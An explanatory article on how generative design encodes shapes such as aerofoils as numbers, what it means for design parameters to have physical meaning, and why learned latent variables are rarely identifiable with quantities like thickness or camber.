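# Human understanding and control of AI-optimised designs whose parameters have no physical meaning

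## How a design is encoded as numbers and optimised

Generative design is a family of engineering methods that use algorithms to produce candidate designs for objects such as wings, brackets or circuits. *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (Regenwetter, Heyrani Nobari and Ahmed, 2021) distinguishes algorithms that follow explicitly programmed rules from those that draw implicitly on existing designs, and dates the rapid spread of deep learning in the field to the years since 2016. In a typical deep-learning system, a neural network (a function with many adjustable weights, which a computer fits to examples) turns a short list of numbers into a shape, and a search program varies the numbers until the shape performs well. Nobody has decided what each number stands for, so an engineer who reads that the third number is 1.3 cannot tell how thick the wing is or where it curves. People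 still have to approve, alter and certify such designs and take the blame if they fail, and it matters how much of this depends on knowing what the numbers mean.

### The design loop

The aerofoil, the cross-section of a wing or blade, is a convenient example because engineers have described it in many ways. The straight line from its front edge to its rear edge is the chord, and engineers usually give other measurements as percentages of the chord's length. The line halfway between the upper and lower surfaces normally bows upward, and the height of that bow above the chord is the camber.

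Automated design of an aerofoil takes four components. The encoding is the rule by which a list of numbers stands for an outline, and the decoder is the function that carries out the rule and returns the outline's coordinates. A simulator computes how air would flow around the outline and condenses the result into a score, the objective, such as drag. An optimiser then uses the scores so far to pick new numbers, and the cycle repeats. Serani and Diez (2024), in *A Survey on Design-space Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Shape Optimization*, write the task in this form:

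minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, hⱼ(x) = 0 and x_low ≤ x ≤ x_high

Here x is the list of design variables, the numbers that the optimiser may change (engineers also call them parameters). The objective f gives each design a score, the constraints g and h express demands such as a minimum lift, and the last condition keeps each variable within a range. The entries of x do not have to be lengths or angles, because the optimiser needs only the score and a check on the constraints.

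Kou, Botero-Bolívar and colleagues (2022), in *Aeroacoustic airfoil shape optimization enhanced by autoencoders*, used the whole loop to search for a quieter section for wind turbine blades. Their simulator combined XFOIL, a fast program for the flow around an aerofoil, with a model of the noise the flow makes at the rear edge. The objective was the sum of the noise levels at three angles of the blade to the wind. Under the constraints, the section had to have at least as much lift as a standard aerofoil, no more drag and no greater thickness. The optimiser was a particle swarm of 40 candidate lists. In each of 80 rounds, it moved every candidate partly towards the best list on that candidate's own path and partly towards the best list in the whole swarm. It replaced any candidate that broke a constraint with a random one.

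### Four encodings of one aerofoil

The oldest of the common encodings comes from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), an American government agency. Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton (1933), in *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections*, reported wind-tunnel tests of a family of outlines that four digits identify. In "NACA 2412" the 2 stands for a maximum camber of 2% of the chord, the 4 places that maximum at 40% of the chord from the front edge, and the 12 gives a maximum thickness of 12%. On a blade with a chord of one metre, the midline therefore rises 2 cm above the chord at a point 40 cm from the front, and the blade is 12 cm thick at its thickest. The decoder is a pair of formulas. With the chord set to length 1, m = 0.02 and p = 0.4, the height of the midline at position x is

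m(2px − x²)/p² in front of the highest point, and m(1 − 2p + 2px − x²)/(1 − p)² behind it.

The other formula gives a thickness profile of fixed form, which the last two digits scale up or down. Anyone with a ruler can work out all three numbers from the finished blade.

Splines give more freedom. A designer places control points around the outline, and a formula generates a smooth curve that follows them, so moving one point moves the nearby surface with it. The NACA 2412 then becomes a list of perhaps a dozen coordinates. Each coordinate is a position in space, but none is the thickness, so a designer who wants a thicker blade has to move several points together. For comparison, Kou and colleagues used the class/shape transformation (CST), a close relative of the spline. It multiplies a basic profile with a round nose and a sharp tail by a weighted sum of simple curves. The weights are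 the design variables, six for the upper surface and six for the lower.

Principal component analysis takes its numbers from examples. The University of Illinois keeps a database of nearly 1,600 real aerofoils, which Chen and Fuge (2018), in *BézierGAN*, resampled to 64 points each, or 128 coordinates per outline. To analyse such a table, a computer first averages all the outlines point by point and subtracts the average from each, which leaves a table of deviations. It then looks for the one pattern of deviation along which the examples differ most. This pattern is the first principal component. The next component is the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation while being at right angles to the first in the mathematical sense, and so on. Any outline in the collection is then approximately

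average outline + x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + x_N z_N

where the z's are the patterns and the x's say how much of each to add. In the language of linear algebra, the z's are eigenvectors of the table's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the amount of variation that its pattern captures. The engineer keeps as many patterns as it takes to reach a chosen share of the total variation and drops the rest. The NACA 2412 is now a handful of coefficients, and their values depend on which other aerofoils happened to be in the collection. Serani and Diez add a practical drawback: if the analysis uses the shapes alone, it gives no route back from the coefficients to the original design variables, such as the dimensions in a company's computer-aided design model.

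An autoencoder obtains its numbers differently, using two neural networks joined end to end. The first, the encoder, converts an outline into a few numbers. In the work of Kou and colleagues, it converts the heights of 198 points into four numbers. The second, the decoder, converts those four numbers back into 198 heights. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make the output match the input as closely as possible across all the examples. Because only four numbers pass from the encoder to the decoder, training produces a compact code for the ways in which aerofoils differ. These four numbers are the latent variables, and the set of all values they can take is the latent space.

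Serani and Diez note that if an autoencoder's two networks contain only linear operations, the best such autoencoder describes exactly the same set of shapes as principal component analysis with the same number of components. A nonlinear autoencoder can describe shapes with fewer numbers, but *Physically Interpretable Feature Learning and Inverse Design of Supercritical Airfoils* (2022) points out that its latent space is much harder to interpret.

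An ordinary autoencoder also has a defect for optimisation: the codes of the real aerofoils lie scattered in the latent space, and a point in the gaps may decode into nonsense. The variational autoencoder closes the gaps. For each latent variable its encoder puts out a mean and a variance, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training then minimises

reconstruction error + k × (distance of the latent distribution from a standard bell curve).

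Kou and colleagues set the weight k to 0.000005. Above 0.01, the network returned the same aerofoil for every input, and below about 0.000004, some random codes decoded into shapes that no blade could have. They also tried different numbers of latent variables and chose four, because the generated shapes resembled the database much less with fewer variables and hardly more with additional ones. The number four therefore reflects the statistics of the outlines in the database, not the number of physical causes of noise or lift.

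The only way to see what a latent variable does to the outline is to change it and look at the result. *Parametric Generative Schemes with Geometric Constraints for Encoding and Synthesizing Airfoils*, a 2022 paper, does this for a variational autoencoder with ten latent variables. Moving six of them one at a time, from −4 to 4, altered the outline in different areas and at different scales. None of the ten had a name, and the paper notes that such a latent space "usually has little explicit link with geometric characteristics".

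### Why engineers give up familiar parameters

The NACA digits are easy to read, but they can describe only one narrow family of shapes. Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026), in *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, describe the later history of the field largely as an effort to overcome that limit. Splines overcome it, but Chen and Fuge identify two faults in them. The designer has to guess how far each control point may move, and there are usually more variables than are needed to describe the real variety of aerofoils.

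Unnecessary variables slow the search for a good design because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. If an engineer tries ten settings of every variable in every combination, five variables give 100,000 outlines and thirty give 10³⁰. At a thousand simulations a second, the search would take under two minutes with five variables and about 3 × 10¹⁹ years with thirty, some two billion times the age of the universe.

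Practical optimisers don't try every point on such a grid, so these figures exaggerate the practical difference. The swarm of Kou and colleagues tried roughly 3,200 lists (40 candidates over 80 rounds) whether each list held twelve numbers or four. Methods that compute the slope of the objective with respect to all the variables at once can also cope with long lists. But a simulation of realistic flow may be slow, so engineers often replace it with a faster statistical model, which needs more training data as the number of variables grows. That is why Serani and Diez consider the problem unusually severe in shape optimisation.

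Another advantage of a learned encoding is that most of its shapes look like aerofoils. Wei and colleagues observe that random changes to an outline mostly give abnormal results, whereas a latent space fitted to real designs keeps the search close to valid ones. Kou and colleagues found that badly chosen ranges for the twelve CST numbers could produce unreasonable shapes that sent XFOIL into an endless loop, so they let each number vary by only 30% around its value for the standard NACA 0012 aerofoil. They could let the latent variables range much more widely. The decoder makes plausible shapes likely but does not guarantee them, and Kou and colleagues kept explicit constraints for both encodings, including a ban on outlines whose upper and lower surfaces cross.

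The results were encouraging for the autoencoder, though less clear than the paper's conclusions suggest. Repeated runs with the CST numbers ended at nearly the same outline, about 1.1 decibels quieter than the NACA 0012 on a scale weighted for human hearing. Three runs with the latent variables ended at different outlines, which were 1.75, 1.11 and 0.96 decibels quieter than the NACA 0012 and had slightly lower drag than the CST design. Only one of the three was clearly quieter than the CST design, and the margin was smaller than the simulator's error of up to about 1 decibel against wind-tunnel measurements. The margin may still be real, because an error common to both encodings would cancel out. The latent search also covered a wider range, which may explain some of the variety in its results.

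A model fitted to past designs can generate plausible new ones, but it tends to imitate what already exists, while a designer often wants something different. Regenwetter and colleagues call this the creativity gap. Engineers also still use simpler methods. In the 112 articles that Serani and Diez reviewed, 80% of the approaches that replace the original variables with a smaller set are linear, mostly variants of principal component analysis. The other 20% are nonlinear, a class that includes autoencoders.

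### What there is to understand

A person who says that nobody understands the quiet aerofoil could mean several things. They could mean that nobody knows what will happen to the blade if the third latent variable goes from 0 to 1. They could also mean that nobody can say why this outline makes less noise than the NACA 0012. An engineer can investigate that without looking at the latent variables, by measuring the outline, plotting the pressure along its surface and comparing the noise at each frequency, as Kou and colleagues did. Or they could mean that nobody knows why the search, which began from random positions, stopped at this outline and not at another with nearly the same score.

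A blade's parameters can have clear meanings even if the search that chose them relied on chance. The digits of a NACA section are easy to interpret, but a swarm optimiser searching over them would depend on chance as much as one searching over latent variables. Engineers also can't predict from the digits alone how a section will perform, and the wind-tunnel tests of 1933 were run to find out.

An argument for pessimism about learned encodings runs these things together. It has four steps:

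1. The parameters have no physical meaning: they correspond to no quantity that an engineer could measure on the object and use to explain its performance.
2. Designers therefore cannot understand the design.
3. Because they cannot understand it, they cannot steer it, that is, bring it to an intended state by deliberate changes.
4. Nobody, then, can oversee the design by examining, correcting or rejecting it on good grounds, and nobody can properly answer for it if it fails.

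Each step needs its own support. Whether the parameters lack physical meaning is partly a factual question about particular encodings, and there are exceptions. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), two latent variables fitted to computed airflow together track the angle at which the aerofoil meets the wind. The inference about understanding depends on the assumption that people must understand a blade through the numbers that generated it. The inference about steering depends on the assumption that designers must work on those numbers directly, but designers also write the objective and the constraints, which concerned noise, lift, drag and thickness in the search for a quiet blade. The last step depends on the claim that a person must be able to explain a design to check it or bear responsibility for it.

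## What it means for a design parameter to have physical meaning

Nobody can check whether a latent variable lacks physical meaning without first saying what physical meaning is. A workable definition is that a design variable has physical meaning if some quantity passes three tests:

1. Measurement: an engineer can measure the quantity on the finished object without the decoder.
2. Control: changing the variable while the others stay fixed changes the quantity predictably, over the variable's whole range.
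3. Explanation: the quantity figures in a physical explanation of the object's performance.

Let D(x) be the object that the decoder makes from the list x, and let Q be the quantity. The variable xᵢ passes the control test in full if Q(D(x)) = h(xᵢ) whatever values the other variables have, where h is a known function that only rises or only falls. It passes in part if increasing xᵢ always changes Q in the same direction, but by an amount that depends on the other variables.

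"Without the decoder" means without any part of the learned model, including an autoencoder's encoder. If running a scanned blade through the encoder counted as measurement, every latent variable would count as having physical meaning.

### The tests applied to four encodings

The thickness digits of a NACA section pass all three tests. Callipers can measure the thickness, and changing the digits from 12 to 15 raises it from 12% to 15% of the chord at any camber. Thickness helps to explain drag and the loss of lift at steep angles. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* reports flows over four symmetric sections, between 4% and 10% thick, in which the maximum lift coefficient (lift adjusted for the size of the blade and the speed and density of the air) ranged from 0.8 to 1.37.

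Camber has an even simpler tie to performance. In the classical theory of thin aerofoils, the lift coefficient is

C = 2π(α − α₀)

where α is the angle, in radians, at which the section meets the air, and α₀ is the angle at which it produces no lift. For a midline of a given form, α₀ is proportional to the camber. It works out at −2.1° for the NACA 2412 and −4.2° for the NACA 4412, so an engineer who doubles the camber has a first estimate of the extra lift before running any simulation. The digit for the position of the camber is slightly less well behaved. If the camber is zero, there is no highest point to move, and every value of the digit gives the same outline.

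A spline's control point usually lies off the surface, so nobody can touch it on the finished blade. An engineer could recover its position by fitting a curve, but only with the spline's formula, which is the decoder. The parameter does better on the control test, because moving the control point moves the nearby surface by a fixed fraction of that distance, and the surface's height can be measured. The height of one small patch rarely explains much of the drag by itself.

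Principal components are just as predictable, because raising a coefficient by one adds the same pattern to the outline whatever the other coefficients are. But an engineer cannot measure the coefficient from a blade without the average outline and the stored pattern, which are both part of the decoder. Whether the coefficient helps explain how the blade behaves is a matter of luck. If its pattern happens to thicken the whole section, the coefficient can explain what thickness explains, but a pattern that fattens the nose and lowers the tail corresponds to nothing in the theory of lift.

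A latent variable of an autoencoder typically has the least physical meaning. *Moving Beyond CAD Parameters* (Lejeune and Husek, 2026) describes latent variables fitted to a family of metal brackets, where changing one variable may alter the distribution of thickness, the overall curvature and the path that forces take through the part, all at once. Lejeune and Husek work for Ansys, which sells software built on such variables and so has little reason to exaggerate this drawback. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the effect of changing one variable may also depend on the values of the others.

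Physical meaning therefore comes in degrees, and an encoding can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Two hard cases

The Reynolds number compares the air's inertia with its internal friction. It is the speed of the air times the chord, divided by the air's kinematic viscosity, a measure of how strongly the air resists shearing. A blade with a chord of one metre has a Reynolds number of about 100,000 in air moving at 1.5 metres a second and one million at 15 metres a second. Nobody could find it by examining the blade alone, yet it is one of the most useful quantities in aerodynamics. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* counts it as a physical parameter, alongside camber and thickness, because it defines the conditions of the flow, and distinguishes these parameters from physical responses such as lift and drag, which result from the flow. The measurement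 test should therefore cover both the object and its conditions of use. This wider test still excludes latent variables, because it requires that a quantity be measurable without a decoder, as the Reynolds number is with a ruler, a thermometer and a wind gauge.

One latent variable in the same work came close to representing the Reynolds number. The researchers trained an autoencoder on frictionless flows with two latent variables, then added flows with friction and a third variable to capture the difference. When the aerofoils were at zero angle to the wind, the size of the third variable fell by about 44% for every tenfold rise in the Reynolds number, for all four in the database. At other angles, its size also grew with the angle, much as drag does, so an engineer could not work out the Reynolds number from its value alone.

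The opposite case is a latent variable that someone has labelled "thickness" after looking at a few samples. Suppose that the true relation, in per cent of the chord, is

thickness = 12 + 2x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂

If the person views samples with x₂ at 0 and moves x₁ from −2 to 2, the section thickens steadily from 8% to 16%, and the label looks right. With x₂ at −2, the same movement thins the section from 14% to 10%. The label describes only one slice through the latent space, and a designer who trusts it at x₂ = −2 will move x₁ the wrong way. Measuring the thickness of several thousand decoded outlines from across the latent space would show whether the label holds throughout it.

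The formula is invented, but there is reason to suspect the same problem in practice. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* used one database in which the flows differed only in the aerofoil's thickness and its angle to the wind. Even so, the best linear combination of the two latent variables accounted for only 13% to 29% of the variation in thickness, depending on the training run. Thickness changes a flow field much less than the angle does, so an autoencoder trained on aerofoil outlines might well represent thickness better.

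### The density in topology optimisation

A variable can also have a physical meaning that nobody has yet found. The best example predates the current learned encodings and comes from topology optimisation, a method for deciding where a part needs material and where it can have holes. The engineer divides a block or plate into many small elements and specifies the loads and supports, and an optimiser decides which elements to fill. It usually minimises compliance, the work that the loads do as the part deforms, while keeping within a limit on the amount of material. A plate of 40,000 elements allows 2^40,000 layouts, or about 10^12,041, according to *Aims, scope, methods, history and unified terminology of computer-aided topology optimization* (Rozvany, 2001). That is too many to test individually, so engineers let each element have a density ρ anywhere between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), which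 allows the optimiser to improve the layout by small adjustments.

If stiffness is proportional to density, the values in between are easy to understand. An element with a density of 0.5 is a plate of half the full thickness, with half the weight and half the stiffness against forces in its own plane. But the best design then contains plates of many thicknesses, which is no use to someone who wants to cut the part from a single sheet. In 1989 Martin Bendsøe, a Danish mathematician, proposed a power law instead:

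E(ρ) = ρ^p E₀, with p > 1

Here E₀ is the Young's modulus of the solid material, its stiffness when stretched. With p = 3, an element at half density has only an eighth of the solid's stiffness. The optimiser therefore produces a better design by filling some elements and emptying others, and intermediate "grey" densities largely disappear from the final design. The rule is called SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalisation). Isotropic means equally stiff in all directions.

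The power law also meant that a grey element could no longer be understood as a thinner plate, since a plate of half thickness has half the stiffness, not an eighth. Bendsøe (2003), in *Aspects of Topology Optimization and Bone-Remodelling Schemes*, explains that engineers call ρ a density because they multiply it by the volume of each element to add up the material. This does not show that any material has the stiffness in the formula. An early name for the method was the "artificial density approach". Rozvany, whose own group promoted it, recalls that most other research groups avoided it until shortly before he wrote. Allaire, Cavallina and colleagues, in *The Homogenization Method for Topology Optimization of Structures*, call SIMP an over-simplified version of an older method whose grey elements are true composites.

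Bendsøe and Sigmund (1999), in *Material interpolation schemes in topology optimization*, showed when a grey element corresponds to something that could exist. The element can be thought of as a sheet of full thickness with many tiny holes, which take up half its area if the density is 0.5. Its stiffness depends on how the holes are arranged, but Hashin and Shtrikman had proved in 1963 that no isotropic mixture of two materials in given proportions can exceed a certain stiffness. A power law that gives a higher stiffness therefore describes no possible composite.

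The condition on the exponent follows from the limits as Ferrer (2019), in *SIMP-ALL*, writes them. An isotropic sheet has a bulk modulus κ, its resistance to being stretched equally in all directions, and a shear modulus μ, its resistance to being skewed. If the holes are empty, the limit on either modulus, as a fraction of its value for the solid sheet, is

ρ / (1 + r(1 − ρ))

where r is κ₀/μ₀ for the bulk modulus and 1 + 2μ₀/κ₀ for the shear modulus, and the subscript 0 marks the solid material. SIMP sets both fractions to ρ^p. At ρ = 1 the two curves meet, with slopes of p for the power law and 1 + r for the limit. Just below that point, the power law stays under the limit only if it is at least as steep, so p must be at least 1 + r. That is also enough at every lower density, because the curve ρ^(−r) never dips below its tangent at ρ = 1. In a thin sheet, κ₀/μ₀ equals (1 + ν)/(1 − ν),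 where ν is Poisson's ratio, the amount by which a material narrows when stretched, relative to the amount by which it lengthens. Substituting this gives the condition of Bendsøe and Sigmund:

p ≥ max{2/(1 − ν), 4/(1 + ν)}

For ν = 1/3, the first expression is 2 ÷ 2/3 = 3 and the second is 4 ÷ 4/3 = 3, so an exponent of 3 is just sufficient. The first expression rises with ν and the second falls, so 3 is the smallest exponent that any material permits in a thin sheet. At a density of 0.5, the limit is a quarter of the solid's stiffness, and the power law gives an eighth, well below it. For steel, with a Poisson's ratio of about 0.3, the condition is p ≥ 3.08, so the customary exponent of 3 is slightly too small. This hardly matters, because the formula exceeds the limit only at densities above about 0.975, and then by less than a tenth of one per cent.

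Staying under the limit does not prove that a suitable composite exists, so Bendsøe and Sigmund constructed some by inverse homogenisation. This technique treats one cell of a repeating pattern as a small structure and adjusts its layout until the average stiffness of the pattern matches the target. Bendsøe reproduces the cells for p = 3 and ν = 1/3. Stiffer cells are possible at the same densities, so these cells contain material in the middle that has no structural role. *A parameteric class of composites with a large achievable range* (2017) later reported simple families of perforated cells that come as close to the limit as numerical accuracy allows, for materials with a positive Poisson's ratio. Researchers in biomechanics use the same cubic law to model the stiffness of spongy bone, a natural counterpart to these composites.

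With such cells available, the density passes all three tests. An engineer can cut out an element and weigh it to measure the filled share, which follows ρ exactly and helps to explain the part's stiffness. Engineers had used the variable for ten years before they had this proof, which required no change to their software. Not knowing what a parameter means is therefore poor evidence that it means nothing. A latent variable is still much less promising than the density was, because it has no obvious candidate for a physical meaning like the filled share. It also comes with a decoder that has many adjustable weights, while the density's rule had a single exponent.

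The proof also holds only under a condition, and optimisers can exploit the cases it leaves out. Ferrer optimised a beam fixed at one end for materials with progressively lower Poisson's ratios, including some that widen when stretched. At ν = −0.9 the condition requires an exponent of 40. With the exponent kept at 3, large grey areas remained in the designs, probably because the formula gave them more stiffness than any composite could have. When that happens, the calculated performance is partly fictitious. Ferrer's alternative rule always stays within the limits. In the most extreme case it reduced the compliance by 35% compared with ordinary SIMP, but he scored both designs with his own rule, and in his conclusions he mentions only "up to 20%" more stiffness.

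The same problem arises in free material optimisation, where the optimiser may choose almost any stiffness at each point and may vary it by direction. *Towards realizable free material optimization via energy bound hierarchy* (2026) compares two limits on this choice and shows that the Hashin–Shtrikman bound is tighter than the bound given by a simple average of the materials' stiffnesses.

### Related properties

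Interpretability depends on the person interpreting. An aerodynamicist can learn a great deal from a Reynolds number that means nothing to most car buyers, while a buyer may know exactly what to expect from a slider marked "sporty", which no instrument can measure. Specialists can sometimes interpret a variable that still has no physical meaning. De Jesus de Araujo Rios (2022), in *Learning-based representations of high-dimensional CAE models for automotive design optimization*, describes an autoencoder that compressed car bodies, each represented by thousands of points, into a few latent variables. Colouring the points by their contribution to each variable suggested that the variables indicate whether a car occupies certain irregular patches of space. These patches do not move with the car. When the same car was in a different position, the encoder gave different values and the decoder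 returned a body that no longer matched the car. Moving a car forward changes neither its dimensions nor its drag, so these values do not measure a property of the car alone.

Disentanglement means that each latent variable changes only one underlying factor, which need not be physical. If two drawing offices had supplied the examples and finished the rear edge in different styles, a perfectly disentangled variable might represent which office drew the example. Variables with physical meaning can also be entangled. A designer may describe a rectangular beam by its width and cross-sectional area, both of which pass the three tests. But widening the beam at a constant area makes it shallower, so one variable changes two dimensions.

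A parameter is smooth if a small change in its value makes a small change in the shape. To examine smoothness, de Jesus de Araujo Rios blended 50 pairs of cars in small steps, once with the autoencoder and once with principal component analysis. Both methods produced plausible cars in between, though the autoencoder's transitions were somewhat less even. But a designer cannot tell from a smooth transition what any single variable measures. Conversely, the number of blades on a wind turbine has an obvious physical meaning but can only change in whole steps.

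Sensitivity is how much the objective changes when a parameter changes. Latent variables can have a large influence without measuring anything. When de Jesus de Araujo Rios used 20 of them to reduce the lift on five cars, the optimiser produced a shape resembling a spoiler, and the average score was 54% better than with 20 principal components. A parameter with a clear meaning may have no influence, like the colour of a blade in a search for lower noise. Sensitivity also varies from one design to the next. If drag is lowest at a certain thickness, and a constraint doesn't set that thickness, a tiny change in thickness there has almost no effect on drag, although thickness still helps to explain why the drag is low.

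## Why learned parameters rarely match physical quantities

A latent variable can mix thickness with camber even in a well-trained model, because many different sets of latent variables can generate exactly the same outlines. The outlines alone don't reveal which set an engineer would recognise, so more examples or a larger network generally won't produce separate variables for thickness and camber. A model is identifiable if the data rule out all but one set, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the variables. An ordinary variational autoencoder isn't guaranteed to be identifiable.

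### A rotation that the data cannot reveal

Suppose that a population of aerofoils follows the rule

camber = 2% + 0.5% × z₁

thickness = 12% + 2% × z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). At z₁ = z₂ = 0 the section has the camber and thickness of the NACA 2412. About two thirds of the population have a camber between 1.5% and 2.5%, and about two thirds are between 10% and 14% thick. A designer with these two sliders can change one quantity without touching the other.

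Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, which gives two new variables:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Solving for z₁ and z₂ and substituting them into the rule gives

camber = 2% + 0.354% × w₁ − 0.354% × w₂

thickness = 12% + 1.414% × w₁ + 1.414% × w₂

Raising w₁ by one now adds 0.354 percentage points of camber and 1.414 points of thickness. Raising w₂ by one adds the same thickness but removes 0.354 points of camber. To thicken the section by two points at constant camber, the designer used to raise z₂ by one, but now has to raise both new sliders, w₁ and w₂, by 0.707.

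The population is the same as before. Each new variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. The standard deviation of the camber is √(0.354² + 0.354²) = 0.5 points, and that of the thickness is √(1.414² + 1.414²) = 2 points, as in the original rule. Each shape also has the same probability density as before. For example, a section with 2.5% camber and 14% thickness lies at (1, 1) on the old axes and at (1.414, 0) on the new ones. Both points are 1.414 from the origin, and the probability density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on that distance.

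A million more aerofoils would therefore fit both descriptions equally well. Every angle other than 45 degrees also gives a pair of sliders that generates the same population.

### What Locatello and colleagues proved

The bell curve looks the same from every direction, so one might hope that a population with some other distribution would reveal its natural axes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this hope fails in general. Their theorem rests on four premises:

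1. There are at least two latent variables, and they are statistically independent. In symbols, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d) with d > 1.
2. Each observation x arises in two steps: chance fixes the latent variables z, and x then depends on z.
3. The learning method has access to the observations only. Nobody has told it the value of any latent variable.
4. Nothing restricts how x depends on z.

Under these premises, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j). Suppose a method finds latent variables that match z perfectly. The true variables could equally well be f(z), in which case the method's variables would completely mix the true ones. The observations would be identical in both cases, so a method that uses only observations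 cannot be right in both.

The proof extends the rotation to other distributions. Suppose camber is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 4%, and thickness any value from 8% to 16%. If these values were rotated directly, the two variables would no longer be independent, because the range of one would depend on the value of the other. Locatello and colleagues therefore convert each variable to a normally distributed one before rotating, and convert it back afterwards. A section with 3.6% camber and 12% thickness is at the 90th percentile for camber and the 50th for thickness. On a standard normal distribution, these percentiles correspond to 1.28 and 0. A rotation by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and −0.91, or the 82nd and 18th percentiles. Doing the same for every section produces two variables that are again evenly spread and independent, but each depends on both camber and thickness.

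Independent component analysis tries to recover independent sources from measurements that mix them, such as two voices from two microphones. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) had shown a similar result two decades earlier: if the mixing function can take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions. A doctor's growth chart illustrates why independence is a weak guide. Age and height go together in children, but a child's age is independent of their height percentile among children of the same age. Height is likewise independent of a child's age percentile among children of the same height. Either pair is enough to work out a child's age and height, and independence gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

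Independence is much more informative in a linear model. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that a rotation of the factors is undetectable in such a model if they are normal, but factors with other distributions can be identified. If camber and thickness are evenly spread, for example, a linear method would find that only the original axes are independent. This no longer works if the decoder can be nonlinear, because the decoder can then compensate for the conversion to percentiles and back. Engineers who replace principal components with a neural network to describe shapes more compactly therefore also lose this way of fixing the axes.

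The theorem leaves room for disentanglement on real data, which Locatello and colleagues note may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. They conclude that success requires inductive biases, which are preferences a method has before it sees any data, and that these biases must suit the data. The usual variational autoencoder has one such bias. Its encoder gives each latent variable its own mean and variance but cannot represent correlated errors between variables, so some rotations can score slightly better than others in training. In the example above, this would probably favour the original sliders. That benefit is an accident of the encoder's design, and a population with a different structure might not share it.

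The first premise, that the factors are independent, is also unrealistic for aerofoils, because a company's thicker sections may well tend to have more camber. Locatello and colleagues expected their result to extend to dependent factors but did not prove it. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves a weaker result without that premise, namely that the model is unidentifiable whenever the distribution of the latent variables does not depend on another observed variable. An unidentifiable model need not mix every latent variable with every other.

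Locatello and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven small-image datasets whose true factors they knew. They used six training methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder designed to encourage disentanglement. They ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights). The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, so a good run with badly chosen settings often scored higher than a bad run with well-chosen ones.

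Without labels, an engineer would not know which runs were good. When Locatello and colleagues took the settings that had scored best on one set of pictures and applied them to another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in only 59% of trials, and in 55% when they also changed the scoring method. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, using over 14,000 models and eight data sets. The pictures were simple and the methods are now several years old, so the percentages may not carry over to aerofoils. But the dependence on the seed is what one would expect if many latent descriptions fit the data about equally well.

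### Why principal components follow variance

Principal component analysis returns the same components every time for a given dataset, apart from their signs, as long as no two components account for the same amount of variation. They are unique because the method, by convention, ranks components by variation and keeps them at right angles, which does not depend on air, lift or drag.

Sometimes the convention picks out familiar quantities. In the population above, increasing thickness moves the upper and lower surfaces apart, while increasing camber moves both in the same direction. One standard deviation of thickness displaces each surface by up to 1% of the chord, and one of camber displaces it by up to 0.5%. Because these two patterns are nearly orthogonal and thickness accounts for about four times as much variance, the analysis would find thickness first and then camber.

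The result changes if thick sections also tend to have more camber. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.6 and, for simplicity, that the two patterns displace the outline equally when their peak displacements are equal. The first component then accounts for 88% of the variation. One standard deviation along it thickens the section by 1.98 points and adds 0.35 points of camber. A second company, whose thick sections had less camber than average, would obtain a first component that thickens the section and reduces its camber. The components differ because the companies drew different blades in the past, although a given blade would have the same aerodynamics whichever company made it.

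Ranking patterns by variance can also lead engineers to discard ones that matter. If the examples differ greatly in thickness and only slightly in the shape of the nose, the engineer may drop the pattern that describes the nose, even if it strongly affects the angle at which the wing stalls. Some engineers therefore include simulation results in the analysis. Serani and Diez classify 49% of the methods in their review as based mainly on geometry, 38% as based on simulation, and 13% as combining the two. Including simulation results makes the largest variations more likely to be physically important, but the method still ranks patterns by variance.

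### Extra information that fixes the axes

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that identifiability can be recovered only by adding structure. The most common addition is an extra observation, u, which accompanies each example and shifts the distribution of the latent variables. It might be the time of a measurement, an experimental condition or a class label.

Such a label can expose a rotation. Suppose the population above consists of glider sections, and we add a group of wind turbine sections with the same averages. The turbine sections vary twice as much in camber and half as much in thickness, so both quantities have a standard deviation of 1% of the chord. On the original axes, z₁ and z₂ are still independent within each group. On the rotated axes, w₁ and w₂ are uncorrelated among the glider sections but have a correlation of −0.88 among the turbine sections.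 Requiring the latent variables to be independent within every group therefore rules out the rotation.

The label would not help if the turbine sections were thicker on average but had the same spread as the glider sections, because the rotated sliders would still be independent within both groups. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, in general, a rotation of normal latent variables cannot be detected if only their means differ between groups.

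Their main theorem covers a much wider class of distortions than rotations, so it needs more groups. Suppose there are n latent variables, and k quantities describe how each one's distribution varies from group to group. For a normal variable whose mean and variance both change, k is 2. The theorem requires nk + 1 groups that differ sufficiently from one another, so when k is 2, two latent variables need five groups and ten need 21. The decoder can be arbitrarily nonlinear, provided that different latent values always give different outputs. Under some further technical conditions, the data then determine each latent variable up to its place in the list and a change of scale. A slider for thickness might run backwards or be compressed at one end, but it wouldn't alter the camber.

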